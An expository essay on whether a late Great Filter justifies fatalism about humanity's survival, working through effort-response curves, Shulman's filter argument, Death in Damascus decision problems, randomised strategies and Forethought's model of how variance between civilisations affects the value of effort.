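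Nobody has grounds for certainty that civilisation will fail, and unless failure is certain, effort can still improve the odds. Suppose an air raid kills one in 100 of the people who stay in bed and one in 200 of those who go to the shelter. Going to the shelter halves the risk of death, even though almost everyone who goes would have lived anyway. Now suppose the raid kills 99 in 100 of those who stay in bed and 98 in 100 of those who go to the shelter. Going doubles the chance of survival, even though it makes no difference to almost everyone who goes.

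### What Bostrom's remark supports

Bostrom wrote that if the filter lies ahead, we have to give up all hope of colonising the galaxy. His stated reason is only that we have no grounds for thinking ourselves luckier than most other species at our stage. This is premise 2 of the fatalist argument, and it supports the claim that we will probably fail, not that we will fail whatever we do. If the late filter is strong, the odds of success are so low that giving up hope is a fair description. He also writes that if almost all intelligent species go extinct before they can colonise space, we must expect our own to go extinct before it reaches technological maturity. Both conclusions are forecasts, and they leave open whether effort could change the odds.

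Another passage in the same essay gives fatalism more support. Bostrom argues that a danger can be the Great Filter only if it destroys virtually all advanced civilisations. Asteroids and supervolcanoes are poor candidates because some civilisations would escape them by luck. A better candidate is a technology that nearly every civilisation discovers and that nearly always leads to disaster.

If a technology destroys nearly all civilisations that develop it, it destroys careful ones as well as reckless ones, unless nearly all of them are reckless. That would be some evidence that ordinary amounts of care change the outcome very little. It wouldn't justify fatalism, because a few civilisations survive, and they may well be the ones that did something unusual. The value of effort therefore depends on how much it raises the chance of success, which can't be determined just from knowing that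 the chance is small.

### Three response curves

Suppose a graph plots the chance of preventing disaster against the total effort people put into preventing it. The height of the curve at our present position is the chance of success, *p*. Its slope there is the marginal effect, the amount one more unit of effort adds to that chance. You can't work out the slope from the height unless you know the curve's shape, and three simple shapes give very different slopes.

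The first shape is a straight line, where each unit of effort adds the same amount to the chance of survival, so its value doesn't depend on the starting chance. Suppose that one of 1,000 laboratories will leak a virus that kills everybody, and nobody knows which one. Making another laboratory safe adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of survival, whether ten are already safe and the chance is 1%, or 500 are safe and the chance is 50%.

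The second shape is the logistic curve, an S that is steep in the middle and almost flat at both ends. It arises when each unit of effort adds the same amount to the log-odds. If *x* is the log-odds, then *p* = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and the slope is *p*(1 − *p*). Forethought writes the marginal effect as α*p*(1 − *p*), where α is how far one unit of effort moves the log-odds. The next table shows the effect of adding 0.1 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 1.105.

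| Chance before | Chance after | Extra successes per million civilisations |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99.09% | about 940 |
| 50% | 52.5% | about 25,000 |
| 1% | 1.10% | about 1,040 |
| 1 in a million | 1.105 in a million | about 0.1 |

The same push adds about 24 times as much to the chance of success when that chance starts at 50% as when it starts at 1%, and about 240,000 times as much as when it starts at one in a million. It also adds little at 99%, where success is already very likely. At the low end of the curve, the gain is about a tenth of the starting chance, so it shrinks proportionally but never reaches zero.

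How much this matters depends on how bad the odds are. Between 5% and 50%, roughly the range consistent with the evidence about the filter, *p*(1 − *p*) varies only from about 0.05 to 0.25, a factor of five. Averaging over one's uncertainty about *p* lowers that factor. Projects can easily differ by more than this in α. If a unit of work adds 0.1 to the log-odds of a project with a 1% chance of success, and only 0.001 to those of a project with a 50% chance, the first project's chance rises about four times as much. Forethought also makes the general point that a very low chance of success need not mean that effort does little.

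The logistic curve is popular with pessimists largely because of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI. In his fictional dialogue for MIRI, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), Amber has invested in a company building drones to trade goods in poor countries, and its head cannot see why anyone worries about security. She begs Coral, a security expert, to advise him, arguing that raising the chance of a secure system from 0% to 10% would do a great deal of good.

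Coral replies that the chance of success doesn't rise in steps of ten percentage points. The odds against the drone company's project are about 1,000,000 to 1, and very tactful advice might shorten them to 200,000 to 1, which takes the chance "from 0.0% to 0.0%". If the project had started with a 15% chance, it would make sense to look for ways to at least double it. The same fivefold improvement in the odds would raise a 15% chance to 47%, but it adds only four chances in a million to the project's actual chance.

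Coral advises giving up on projects nobody can save and, if possible, starting a different one under somebody who understands security. This is good advice for choosing between projects, provided there is another one. The dialogue offers no evidence that efforts to protect civilisation lie on a logistic curve, or that we are near the bottom of it.

### Problems of unknown difficulty

The third shape applies to all-or-nothing problems of unknown difficulty. Owen Cotton-Barratt worked out the mathematics in the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014). His examples include building an economical fusion reactor and settling the Goldbach conjecture, a problem about prime numbers. He assumes that each problem is solved once total effort reaches some threshold, and that effort below the threshold achieves nothing.

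If you don't know even the order of magnitude of the threshold, a natural starting point is to give every order of magnitude the same probability. Let *x* be the least effort that might be enough and *y* the most that might be necessary. The chance that a total effort of *z* is enough is then

log(*z*/*x*) / log(*y*/*x*).

Suppose the range from *x* to *y* covers ten orders of magnitude. Then each tenfold increase in total effort adds 10 percentage points to the chance of success, and each doubling adds about 3, so going from 1,000 workers to 2,000 adds as much as going from one million to two million.

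Each additional worker therefore adds less than the one before. In this example, the thousand-and-first worker adds about one chance in 23,000 of success, and the worker who joins a million others adds about one in 23 million. In general, after *z* units of effort, one more unit adds 1/(*z* × ln(*y*/*x*)). If people have already tried the easier half of the range without success, the threshold must lie in the other half, and the next doubling adds 6 percentage points instead of 3. Cotton-Barratt also considers a version with no upper limit on the difficulty, where the value of the next unit is still inversely proportional to the effort already spent.

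*Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* uses the same formula to show the mistake of treating a best guess as exact. Suppose you estimate that a problem needs 1,000 units of effort and the world is on course to supply 990. If the estimate were exactly right, ten more units would turn failure into success. If your uncertainty spans ten orders of magnitude, they raise the chance of success by about 0.04 percentage points. The post recommends "moderate fatalism", or accepting that you probably won't make the difference while believing that the small extra chance justifies the work. This attitude is sensible, but "fatalism" is the wrong word for it because the work does improve the odds.

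Giving every order of magnitude equal weight is a way to reason from ignorance, and specific knowledge should replace it. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* treats a 10% chance of success per doubling of resources as typical. A problem ten times harder would still have only a 10% chance after a thousandfold increase in resources. The post argues that few problems are that hard if they have a solution and somebody has a plan of attack, conditions that teleportation doesn't meet. A comment on the post gives an example where specific knowledge shows that some doublings achieve much more than others. When COVID-19 appeared, raising total spending on a vaccine from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing, because neither sum could supply billions of people, while raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have made an appreciable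 difference.

The model also assumes that success is possible. A reader asked Cotton-Barratt how long one should expect to practise the levitation spell from Harry Potter before it works. He answered that the model's result should be multiplied by the probability that the task is possible. If there is only one chance in a billion that any achievable amount of effort would save us, each doubling of effort adds 3% of a billionth to the chance of success.

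A low chance of success changes the marginal effect of effort differently on each of these three curves. Going from a 50% chance to a 1% chance leaves the effect of one more unit of effort unchanged on the straight line and divides it by about 25 on the logistic curve. When the unknown threshold is spread over ten orders of magnitude, the same change multiplies the effect by about 80,000, because a 1% chance there means that hardly anyone has started work. If the chance is low because the whole range of plausible difficulty is higher, one more unit adds as much as before, unless the range lies entirely above the effort people will put in, in which case it adds nothing.

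### Log-odds as a measure of worth

In 2022 Yudkowsky went further and proposed the log-odds of survival as a goal. He thought humanity had almost no chance of solving AI alignment, the problem of making powerful AI systems pursue what people want, and suggested that people aim to help humanity "die with dignity", with dignity measured by those log-odds. Doubling negligible odds leaves them negligible, but it adds one bit of dignity, as much as doubling the odds from 1:1 to 2:1.

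*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* presents the proposal as a remedy for despair. People who believe nothing they do has a decent chance of working often do nothing, instead of whatever would help most. They could try to change their psychology, which is hard. They could persuade themselves that the odds are better than they are, but one false belief tends to distort others. Or they could adopt a goal they can make visible progress on. Ladish, in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, doesn't dispute the aim of raising the log-odds but finds the talk of dying demotivating. He prefers "play to your outs", a phrase from card games, where an "out" is a card that would turn a losing hand into a winning one.

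Measuring effort by the log-odds of survival may help some people stay motivated, but it is the wrong way to measure what an effort is worth. Expected value, as set out in *Expected Utility Maximization*, weights each outcome by its probability, not its log-odds. Doubling the odds of survival always adds one bit to the log-odds, but doubling them from 1 to 1 raises the chance of survival by about 17 percentage points, while doubling them from one in a million raises it by one in a million. Anyone who cares about survival should prefer the first improvement about 170,000 times as strongly.

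The two measures can even rank two plans differently. Suppose that plan A gives humanity a 1% chance of survival, while plan B is equally likely to give a 3% chance or a 0.1% chance. If a million civilisations chose plan A, about 10,000 would survive, and if they chose plan B, about 15,500 would. But the average log-odds are about −4.6 under plan A and −5.2 under plan B, so a person who maximised average log-odds would choose A, and about 5,500 fewer civilisations would survive. That person would also have a reason not to investigate plan B. Before anyone investigates, plan B's overall chance is 1.55%, with log-odds of about −4.2. Learning whether the true chance is 3% or 0.1% would lower the log-odds to about −5.2 on average, even though it would make nobody less likely to survive.

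Log-odds are still useful for tracking progress. Two people digging a tunnel can agree on how many metres they have dug while disagreeing about how many are left. Similarly, an optimist and a pessimist might agree that a discovery doubled the odds of survival, even though they would disagree about its effect in percentage points.

An estimate of *p*, the chance of success, should already include the work that other people will probably do. If later workers bring humanity up to even odds, adding 0.1 to the log-odds today will eventually raise the chance of success by 2.5 percentage points. But someone who expects later workers to do that should not put the chance at one in a million now.

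Small probabilities can still matter even if we reject log-odds as a measure of worth. When the chance of survival is one in a million, adding 0.1 to the log-odds raises it by only about one in ten million. If failure would kill all of the roughly eight billion people alive today, that increase would save about 800 lives on average, not counting anyone born later. The gain doesn't show in Yudkowsky's "0.0% to 0.0%" because the figures are rounded.

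A person who works for such a gain will almost certainly fail, and *On expected utility, part 2* argues that choosing to lose predictably can still make sense. But a reader of that essay asked how sure anyone can be, in a real emergency, that a 1% chance of a rescue is really 1%. This doubt is much more serious at one in a million, where a small mistake in the argument could mean that the true gain is zero.

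### What an extreme filter would imply

In the extreme case, a trillion civilisations reached our stage and none expanded visibly. On the logistic curve, adding 0.1 to the log-odds of a one-in-a-trillion chance raises it by about one in ten trillion. By the earlier reckoning, that gain is worth less than a thousandth of one life today. If success instead depends on passing an unknown threshold, a trillion failures would be strong evidence that the threshold lies above nearly everything civilisations attempt, and 3 points per doubling would no longer be a reasonable guess.

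Whatever the shape of the curve, the gain from effort also can't exceed the chance of success with that effort. Suppose that one civilisation in 100 makes a serious attempt to save itself, and that the average chance of success across all civilisations is one in a trillion. Even if every success came from the civilisations that tried, their average chance would be only one in ten billion. We therefore can't expect a similar attempt to raise our chance by more than that, unless we differ from them in some way that affects the chance of success. The gain could be far smaller, and one person's share of it smaller still.

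This comes close to what the fatalist wanted, and it follows from the numbers without relying on a confusion about "if" or fate. But it assumes a filter far stronger than the evidence requires, and it limits only the chance of visible expansion, not the chance of survival. The limit is also higher for rarer attempts. If only one civilisation in a billion ever tries something, the same calculation allows a chance of success as high as one in 1,000.

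## Whether choosing a plan is evidence that it fails

The failure of other civilisations is stronger evidence against a plan the more of them tried it. Carl Shulman used this point to make the strongest filter-based case for despair in *Future Filter Fatalism* (2012). Suppose that much of the filter lies ahead, so that almost all civilisations like ours fail to settle the stars. Then civilisations like ours almost never adopt a plan that works. Our adopting a plan is therefore strong evidence that it won't work, however good it looks, because similar civilisations would have found it attractive too.

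This is a better argument than the fatalism that Chrysippus and Dummett answered. On this argument, some plan could save us and we could carry it out if we chose to, but we have a reason to doubt that the plan we choose will be the one that works.

Shulman also says that to escape the argument, we would have to think the plan very good on its merits and be very confident that we were "highly unusual" in adopting it or anything as good. A bizarre fluke that made the plan possible might justify that confidence, but awareness of the Great Filter would not, because it is probably common among civilisations at our stage. Shulman concedes that a plan might improve our chances while leaving us almost certain to fail.

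### Death in Damascus

Shulman compares our position to a story that the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper told in 1978. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then tells him, "I am coming for you tomorrow." The man buys a camel and flees overnight to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo.

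Armendt's *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (2019) traces versions of the tale back to at least the ninth century. Gibbard and Harper added details that turned it into a problem about rational choice. Death works from an appointment book, which he fills in weeks ahead using very reliable predictions of where people will be. The man dies only if the book lists the city he is in, and nothing he does now can change the entry. But if he leans towards Aleppo, that is strong evidence that the book lists Aleppo, so Damascus looks safer, until he leans towards Damascus and the same reasoning makes Aleppo look safer. Armendt shows that if the man keeps revising his beliefs, he can end up thinking the two entries equally likely, with no reason to prefer either city.

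Philosophers disagree about how to choose in such cases. Evidential decision theory rates an act by how well things will probably go given that one does it, while causal decision theory rates it by what it would bring about. *Death in Damascus*, an article on the problem, points out that an evidential reasoner expects to die whichever city they choose. They will therefore choose the more comfortable place to spend a last day. People who despair about existential risk can reason the same way, concluding that if every plan ends in failure, we may as well do whatever is most pleasant in the meantime.

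The comparison is imperfect, because nobody is predicting what humanity will do. Turchin and Yampolskiy, in *“Cheating Death in Damascus” Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, argue that our being typical has the same effect as a predictor, because if we resemble the civilisations that failed, we will make the same mistake. Our position is also worse than the man's, because he would almost certainly be safe in the city he doesn't choose, whereas the plans we reject may be as useless as the one we adopt.

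### Common plans and rare plans

How much the silence counts against a plan depends on how many civilisations tried it. Suppose that 1,000 civilisations reached our stage, that half tried a certain plan, and that the plan gives a civilisation a 10% chance of expanding visibly. Each civilisation then has a 5% chance of trying the plan and succeeding. The chance that none succeeds is 0.95¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 in 10²³. But if only one in 1,000 tried the plan, the chance of silence is about 90%.

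The next table starts with a 50% chance that the plan works one time in ten and a 50% chance that it never works. It is based on the assumption that nothing else works.

| Share of the 1,000 civilisations that try the plan | Chance of silence if the plan works one time in ten | Probability that it works, after seeing the silence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 5 in 10²³ | practically zero |
| 1 in 10 | 4 in 100,000 | 0.004% |
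| 1 in 100 | 37% | 27% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 48% |

Silence therefore rules out common plans that work this well, but is almost no evidence about rare ones. In general, if *N* civilisations reach our stage, a share *a* of them try the plan, and it works with probability *w*, the chance of silence is (1 − *aw*)ᴺ. When *aw* is small, that chance depends almost entirely on the expected number of successes, *N* × *a* × *w*. So how unusual we would have to be in trying the plan depends on how many civilisations reached our stage.

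Shulman's phrase about adopting anything "as good" means that an original plan does not escape the argument if other civilisations were equally original and their plans were equally good. Suppose that each of 1,000 civilisations invents a plan that no other civilisation thinks of, and that each plan has a one in ten chance of working. The chance that all the plans fail, leaving silence, is only about 2 in 10⁴⁶.

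A numerical example also illustrates his concession. Suppose a plan raises a civilisation's chance of success tenfold, from one in a million to one in 100,000. Civilisations that adopt it still fail 99.999% of the time. If half of 1,000 civilisations adopted it, the sky would still be silent more than 99% of the time, so the silence is hardly any evidence against the plan. The silence rules out plans that often work, but it doesn't distinguish a slightly helpful plan from a useless one.

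A silent sky is also no evidence against a plan that leads to survival without expansion. Suppose a plan saves one civilisation in ten, but only one in 1,000 survivors ever expands visibly. If 500 civilisations tried it, about 50 would survive, and there would be about a 95% chance that none of them expanded visibly. Shulman's argument is about plans for reaching the stars, so it applies to plans for survival only to the extent that survivors tend to spread.

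### What our own choice adds

So far we have calculated as if we knew what share of civilisations try the plan. Nobody knows this, but our own behaviour is evidence about it. Shulman's claim about "the mere fact that we adopt" a plan concerns this evidence.

Suppose you think it equally likely that half of all civilisations adopt the plan or that only one in 1,000 does, and again give even odds that it works one time in ten or never. After seeing that 1,000 civilisations left no trace, you should put the probability that the plan works at 31%, mostly because it may be a rare plan that hardly anyone has tested. Then you learn that humanity has adopted it, which is 500 times as likely if the plan is common as if it is rare. The plan is therefore almost certainly common, and the probability that it works falls to about 0.2%. If humanity had turned the plan down instead, the probability would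 have risen to 38%.

Our choice matters here only as a sample of what civilisations choose. Someone who already knew exactly how common the plan was would learn nothing more about the plan from seeing us adopt it. For the same reason, if we know that we have the plan only because of an extraordinary accident, our adopting it is little evidence that many others did the same, and so little evidence that it fails.

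### What a choice reveals and what it causes

Adopting the plan in this example does not make it less effective, because whether it works was settled before we chose. Our choice is only evidence of whether it works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* advises people deliberating to attend to what an act would influence rather than what it is evidence for. Shulman's evidence still matters under this advice, because it is evidence about what the plan would bring about.

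Andy Egan's Murder Lesion problem, which Armendt discusses, has the same structure. Mary is considering whether to shoot her rival, Alfred. She has trained and expects she would hit him. But a certain brain lesion makes people both attempt murder and miss, and most people who shoot have it. Shooting would not give Mary the lesion, but if she finds herself inclined to shoot, she probably already has it and will probably miss.

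Egan offered the case as a counterexample to causal decision theory, which seemed to imply that Mary should shoot. Armendt replies that the theory implies this only given her initial beliefs. Once she has noticed her inclination to shoot and lowered her estimate of her aim, the theory implies that she should not shoot. Likewise, a civilisation that notices it is drawn to a plan should lower its estimate of the plan's chance of success, and then compare the plan's likely effects with those of the alternatives.

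Mary has a safe alternative, since her life goes on tolerably if she doesn't shoot, but a civilisation facing a late filter has none. Doing nothing is also a strategy, probably a very common one, and the silence is at least as strong evidence against it. In the last example, there is a 0.2% chance that the plan is one that works one time in ten, so a civilisation that adopts it has about a one in 5,500 chance of surviving, while a civilisation that does nothing has no chance. Evidential and causal reasoners can agree that the plan is better unless it requires too great a sacrifice. Shulman's argument can greatly reduce a plan's value and change which plan is best, but it gives no reason to prefer giving up.

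The two theories disagree about a proposal Paul Almond made in a comment on a draft of Turchin and Yampolskiy's paper. We would adopt a policy of never becoming visible to other civilisations that have a similar policy, unless we learned that the filter was no longer a danger. If we did this, civilisations like ours probably did it too, and the sky may be silent because they are hiding rather than because they failed. Adopting the policy would therefore be some evidence that they survived, but it would do nothing to stop a plague or a war on Earth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a good decision as one that aims "for the good and not just signs of the good". Turchin and Yampolskiy nevertheless regard Almond's reasoning as correct under a variant of updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses a general policy rather than a single act.

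### If few civilisations came before us

The economist James Miller compares humanity to a person about to climb a mountain who believes that everyone who tried before has died. According to *New Approaches on What the Fermi Paradox Means for the Future* (2020), an account of one of Miller's lectures that he checked, an audience member added that the climber might discover near the summit that many people had crossed safely and built villages on the far side, where nobody below could see them. A third possibility, that nobody has climbed the mountain before, matters more for Shulman's argument. The climber would then have no earlier deaths to learn from, and no reason to distrust a route just because it looks obvious.

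An early filter would put us in that position. Suppose that before looking at the sky you think it equally likely that no civilisation reached our stage before us or that 1,000 did. You also think it equally likely that the plan works one time in ten or that it never works, and you know that half of all civilisations try it. The silence almost rules out 1,000 earlier civilisations combined with a plan that sometimes works. The other three combinations remain equally likely, and the plan sometimes works in only one of them, so the probability that it ever works falls from 50% to 33%. If you had started out 80% confident that nobody came before us, it would fall only to 44%.

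Sandberg and colleagues found a substantial probability that we are alone, so someone who accepts their estimate should discount a plan only modestly for being obvious. The self-indication assumption would restore most of Shulman's argument. In this example, it favours the crowded universe by about 1,000 to one, which would cut the plan's probability of success from 33% to 0.1%. Anyone who rejects that assumption, or who applies it to simulated observers as Xu suggests, does not have this reason for pessimism about the plan.

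### Cheap and obvious plans

Miller and Felton (2017), in *The Fermi paradox, Bayes’ rule, and existential risk management*, turned the same idea into practical advice. In a passage that Turchin and Yampolskiy quote, they reason that a strategy is less likely to work for us the more likely it is that other civilisations tried it and failed. Strategies with low costs, few side effects and good apparent prospects are the most likely to have a long record of failure, because almost every civilisation would try them. Miller and Felton conclude that the Fermi paradox should "nudge us away" from such strategies.

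The evidence from choosing a plan should probably shift the choice only slightly. A plan that costs a hundredth as much as its rival is still better value after a tenfold discount to its chance of success, as long as the two looked equally promising at first and the rival gets no discount of its own. The size of the discount also depends on what other civilisations did, not just what they thought of. An obvious plan can be rare in practice if civilisations neglect it, quarrel about it or start too late. Humanity has not carried out every cheap precaution people have thought of, and if other civilisations are like us, they probably didn't either.

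### Choosing at random

If Death can predict any reason the man might have for choosing a city, the man could toss a coin instead. A coin that Death cannot predict raises his chance of survival from almost zero to one half. Turchin and Yampolskiy take the idea of randomising from *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a 2017 paper by Soares and Levinstein that discusses the original problem.

Even this case is controversial. *Dicing with death*, a blog post about a 2014 paper by Arif Ahmed, considers a man who can pay a small fee to let such a coin decide. Causal decision theory seems to tell him not to pay, because while he is undecided he thinks he has a 50% chance of surviving in either city, so the coin appears to add nothing. But an onlooker who knows how well Death predicts would urge him to pay.

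Turchin and Yampolskiy apply the coin toss to humanity's choice of strategy. If every reasonable strategy has already failed for the civilisations that chose it, we could decide at random which technologies to develop and which to abandon, or what form of global coordination to adopt. If 100 civilisations have failed, they suggest about seven binary choices, because seven choices give 128 combinations. A random choice would then give us roughly a 1% chance of survival at best.

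That limit comes from considering what we would see if randomising worked better. If it saved one civilisation in ten, about ten of the 100 would have survived, and we would not see an empty sky. If it saves one in 128, the sky stays empty about 46% of the time even if all 100 try it. The limit assumes that the other civilisations randomised too. The words "at best" matter because nobody knows that any of the 128 combinations is safe, whereas the man in the story knows that one of the two cities is.

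Randomising might itself be the filter. If every civilisation responds to the silence by abandoning its best plan for a random one, nearly all of them may fail for that reason, causing the very silence they were responding to. Turchin and Yampolskiy propose to avoid this by first tossing a coin to decide whether to randomise at all, so that about half of all civilisations follow their best plan. But if the best plan worked one time in ten, and about half of 100 civilisations followed it, the chance of silence would be only about 0.6%. The coin toss keeps good plans from being abandoned everywhere, but it doesn't help if all the good-looking plans are bad.

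In a comment on an earlier post by Turchin, also titled *"Cheating Death in Damascus" Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, Vladimir Slepnev questioned whether randomness was the answer. In his example, you are the second student to take an exam whose only question is which fruit the examiner has in mind. The first student was as clever as you and failed. That student probably said "apple", so you should choose something else, and after *N* failures you should avoid the *N* most likely answers. Slepnev first concluded that randomising made no sense, since one fruit must be the best guess, but he then withdrew this conclusion for students who don't know whether they are first or second.

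A version with two students and two fruits shows why the order matters. Say the examiner is thinking of an apple with probability 60% and a banana with probability 40%. If the students know their places, the first can say "apple" and the second "banana", and one of them is certain to be right. If neither knows and both choose "apple", the chance that anyone is right is 60%. If each tosses a fair coin to choose a fruit, the chance is 75%, because both guess wrong only a quarter of the time. Civilisations cannot tell one another their places in the queue, so 100 civilisations that each assumed 100 predecessors would all choose the same unusual strategy and fail. Turchin and Yampolskiy suggest that the age of the universe might serve as a rough substitute for knowing one's place.

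Randomising also has a downside if the filter is early. Suppose our best plan would give us a 50% chance of survival with an early filter and none with a late one, while a random strategy would give us 1% either way. The best plan is then the better choice for anyone who thinks an early filter is more than 2% likely. Turchin and Yampolskiy call their proposal a last resort, a "plan D", and recognise that it makes sense only if other explanations of the silence are false. It also requires the world to agree on a single random strategy and stick to it, which is far beyond what current politics can achieve.

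### A filter needs a cause

Stuart Armstrong objects to treating the Great Filter as an opponent that counters each move, a view that arguments about predecessors who thought of everything can encourage. *The Great Filter isn’t magic either*, his post prompted by a talk by Miller, argues that if advanced civilisations destroy themselves, something in particular destroys them, and we can study the candidates. Armstrong asks whether nuclear war, for example, is really 99.999% likely to end our civilisation, and notes that each year without one makes that figure less credible. Overcoming million-to-one odds in favour of a late filter would take only about 20 bits of contrary evidence, where one bit halves the odds.

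How strongly the peaceful years count as evidence against a high risk depends on how long the danger lasts. If a constant yearly risk destroys 99.999% of civilisations within a century, the chance of surviving the first 80 years is about one in 10,000, so our having survived them is strong evidence against a risk that high. If it takes 1,000 years to destroy the same share, the chance is about 40%, and our survival is very weak evidence.

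A reader of Armstrong's post also replied that the cause might be general rather than specific. For instance, if technology keeps making destruction easier, each danger could look manageable even though at least one would almost certainly prove fatal. Studying the dangers one at a time would then make the outlook seem too hopeful. But people can look for evidence of a general cause too.

Armstrong also doubts that earlier civilisations did everything we might do. The people who run the world do not seem to take the Great Filter seriously, and if that is normal, we needn't worry much about predecessors who took it seriously. He suggests that, ideally, powerful people would take the argument seriously and we would have evidence that persuading them was hard. He acknowledges that success would suggest persuading them was easier than it looked. Still, a late filter becomes less probable whenever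 we discover something about ourselves that would be unlikely if there were one.

Being unusual has this effect only if the unusual feature would help. Suppose the filter is either early or late, and a serious worldwide effort to prevent disaster saves either half the civilisations that attempt it or none. Suppose also that these four combinations are equally likely once we have taken the silence into account. One civilisation in 100 makes such an effort if the filter is early, or if it is late and the effort is useless. But if the filter is late and the effort works, hardly any civilisation can have made the effort, or the sky would not be silent, so suppose the share is then one in a million.

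Now suppose that humanity makes the effort. This almost eliminates the combination of a late filter and an effort that works, and leaves the other three equally likely. The probability of a late filter falls from one half to one third, as Armstrong's argument implies, and so does the probability that the effort works, as Shulman's argument implies. But choosing a plan can be evidence against the plan and still greatly raise our estimate of a civilisation's chance of success. If nothing else can save us, our overall chance rises from about 0.1%, when we didn't know whether humanity would make the effort, to about 17%.

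## Differences between civilisations and chance within them

A 90% failure rate among civilisations at our stage could mean that any of them could have had a different outcome, or that every outcome was fixed in advance. How much difference effort can make depends on which is closer to the truth.

Fin Moorhouse explored this problem in *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (Forethought, January 2026), which is built around a formal model by Carlo Leonardo Attubato. It begins with the example of a campaign for a bill in a city council. You might put the bill's chances at 50% because the councillors are undecided, or because they will all follow the mayor, who has already made a decision you don't know. Lobbying a few councillors is much more promising if they are undecided.

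The essay then describes a thought experiment in which we watch millions of civilisations like ours play out. The essay is about flourishing, which it defines as a mostly great future for a civilisation that survives, but the same reasoning applies to survival. Counting the successes would give us the failure rate, but wouldn't show whether the failures could have gone differently, because each civilisation plays out only once. To learn that, we would have to run the same civilisation many times with small changes. The absence of visible alien civilisations is at best a count of failures, so it can't show how easily each outcome could have been different.

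### Splitting up the variation

On the logistic curve, the marginal effect of effort is α*p*(1 − *p*), where α is how far one unit of effort moves the log-odds. Forethought calls α the control parameter, or control. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) measures the variation within a civilisation, or how open its outcome still is. If control is the same everywhere, the average marginal effect is α × E[*p*(1 − *p*)], where E is the average over all civilisations.

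Write *p̄* for the average of *p*. The variance, Var(*p*), is the average squared distance between *p* and *p̄*, which equals E[*p*²] − *p̄*². Therefore

E[*p*(1 − *p*)] = E[*p*] − E[*p*²] = *p̄* − (*p̄*² + Var(*p*)) = *p̄*(1 − *p̄*) − Var(*p*).

If each success scores 1 and each failure scores 0, the score of a randomly chosen civilisation has variance *p̄*(1 − *p̄*). Part of this variance, Var(*p*), comes from lasting differences between civilisations. The rest comes from chance within each civilisation, which is the only part where a small push can change the outcome. For a given average, any spread in *p* therefore lowers the average marginal effect.

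The next table applies the formula to three ways of getting a 10% average. The last column shows what would happen if every civilisation added 0.1 to its log-odds.

| Chances of success | Total variation | Variation between civilisations | Variation within civilisations | Extra successes per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every civilisation has a 10% chance | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 | about 9,400 |
| A tenth have a 90% chance and the rest about 1.1% | 0.09 | 0.071 | 0.019 | about 1,900 |
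| A tenth are certain to succeed and the rest certain to fail | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |

If promising civilisations have a 90% chance of success and unpromising ones have a 1.1% chance, the push adds about 0.9 percentage points to the chance of each promising civilisation and only 0.1 to that of each unpromising one. But there are nine times as many unpromising civilisations, so they account for slightly more than half of the extra successes.

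### Uncertainty about our own chance

If you don't know which of these civilisations you live in, the spread of *p* among them is also your uncertainty about your own *p*. The formula works the same way if you are unsure about something that all civilisations share, such as whether a technology that everyone eventually discovers is deadly. In both cases, the average, *p̄*, is your overall probability of success, and Var(*p*) measures how unsure you are about the underlying chance.

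For someone with almost no idea of that chance, Forethought starts from the Jeffreys prior, a standard way to represent ignorance that gives extra weight to values near 0 and 1. Under this prior, a chance below one in 10,000 is only about ten times less plausible than a chance between 45% and 55%. Treating every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely would make it 1,000 times less plausible, which seems overconfident. The Jeffreys prior has an average of 0.5 and a variance of 0.125, so the expected marginal effect is proportional to 0.25 − 0.125, or 0.125, which is half of what it would be if we knew that the chance was 50%.

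Moorhouse's best-guess distribution for the chance of flourishing is more pessimistic than the Jeffreys prior. It puts most of the weight on chances very close to zero, about 10% on chances between 10% and 95%, and a little on chances near 100%. This uncertainty makes the expected marginal effect of work on flourishing about 60% lower than it would be if the chance were known to equal the distribution's average.

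The essay estimates a smaller penalty for survival because we know more about it. On its numbers, work on survival looks about twice as good relative to work on flourishing as it did before, which implies a penalty of roughly 20%. Whether humanity flourishes depends heavily on unanswered philosophical questions, whereas near misses with nuclear weapons seem to show that survival is not guaranteed. We can also easily imagine surviving if technology stays close to its present level, since we know we can live with that.

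The near misses are weaker evidence than the essay suggests. They show that a terrible war was possible, but humanity might have recovered from it, so someone who thinks recovery was certain can still believe that survival is guaranteed.

### Why the penalty is modest

Moorhouse was struck by how small the penalties are, even when the outcome looks almost entirely predetermined. They are small because a few civilisations with open outcomes are enough to keep most of the value of effort. Suppose that 85% of civilisations are doomed, 5% are bound to succeed and 10% have an even chance. The average chance of success is again 10%, and nine civilisations in ten have a fixed fate. But the average of *p*(1 − *p*) is 10% of 0.25, or 0.025, more than a quarter of the 0.09 we would get if every civilisation had a 10% chance.

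If the alternative to a fixed outcome is an even chance, you would have to be more than 99.96% sure that the outcome was fixed to cut the effect to a thousandth of that 0.09. Even great uncertainty about the odds reduces the effect far less. If you think the odds of success could be anything from a million to one against to a million to one in favour, with equal weight on every order of magnitude, the expected effect is about a seventh of what it would be if you knew the odds were even.

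Cotton-Barratt, whose note gave Forethought the original idea, found something similar when studying research problems of unknown difficulty. Suppose the hardest plausible version of a problem would take 100 times the effort already spent on it. Raising that limit to a trillion times divides the value of further work by only six, because the value depends on the logarithm of the limit. Apart from problems that are probably impossible, Cotton-Barratt makes an exception for problems that nobody could solve soon, such as sending people to other stars, where more work now may be worth very little.

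Chances could plausibly be more extreme because success and failure can both reinforce themselves. Forethought gives the example of methods for finding errors. Good methods improve people's beliefs, and better beliefs help them spot flaws in their methods. Similarly, institutions that work fairly well can build trust, which makes them easier to improve. A civilisation that enters such a cycle may be almost certain to flourish, while one that doesn't may have no chance.

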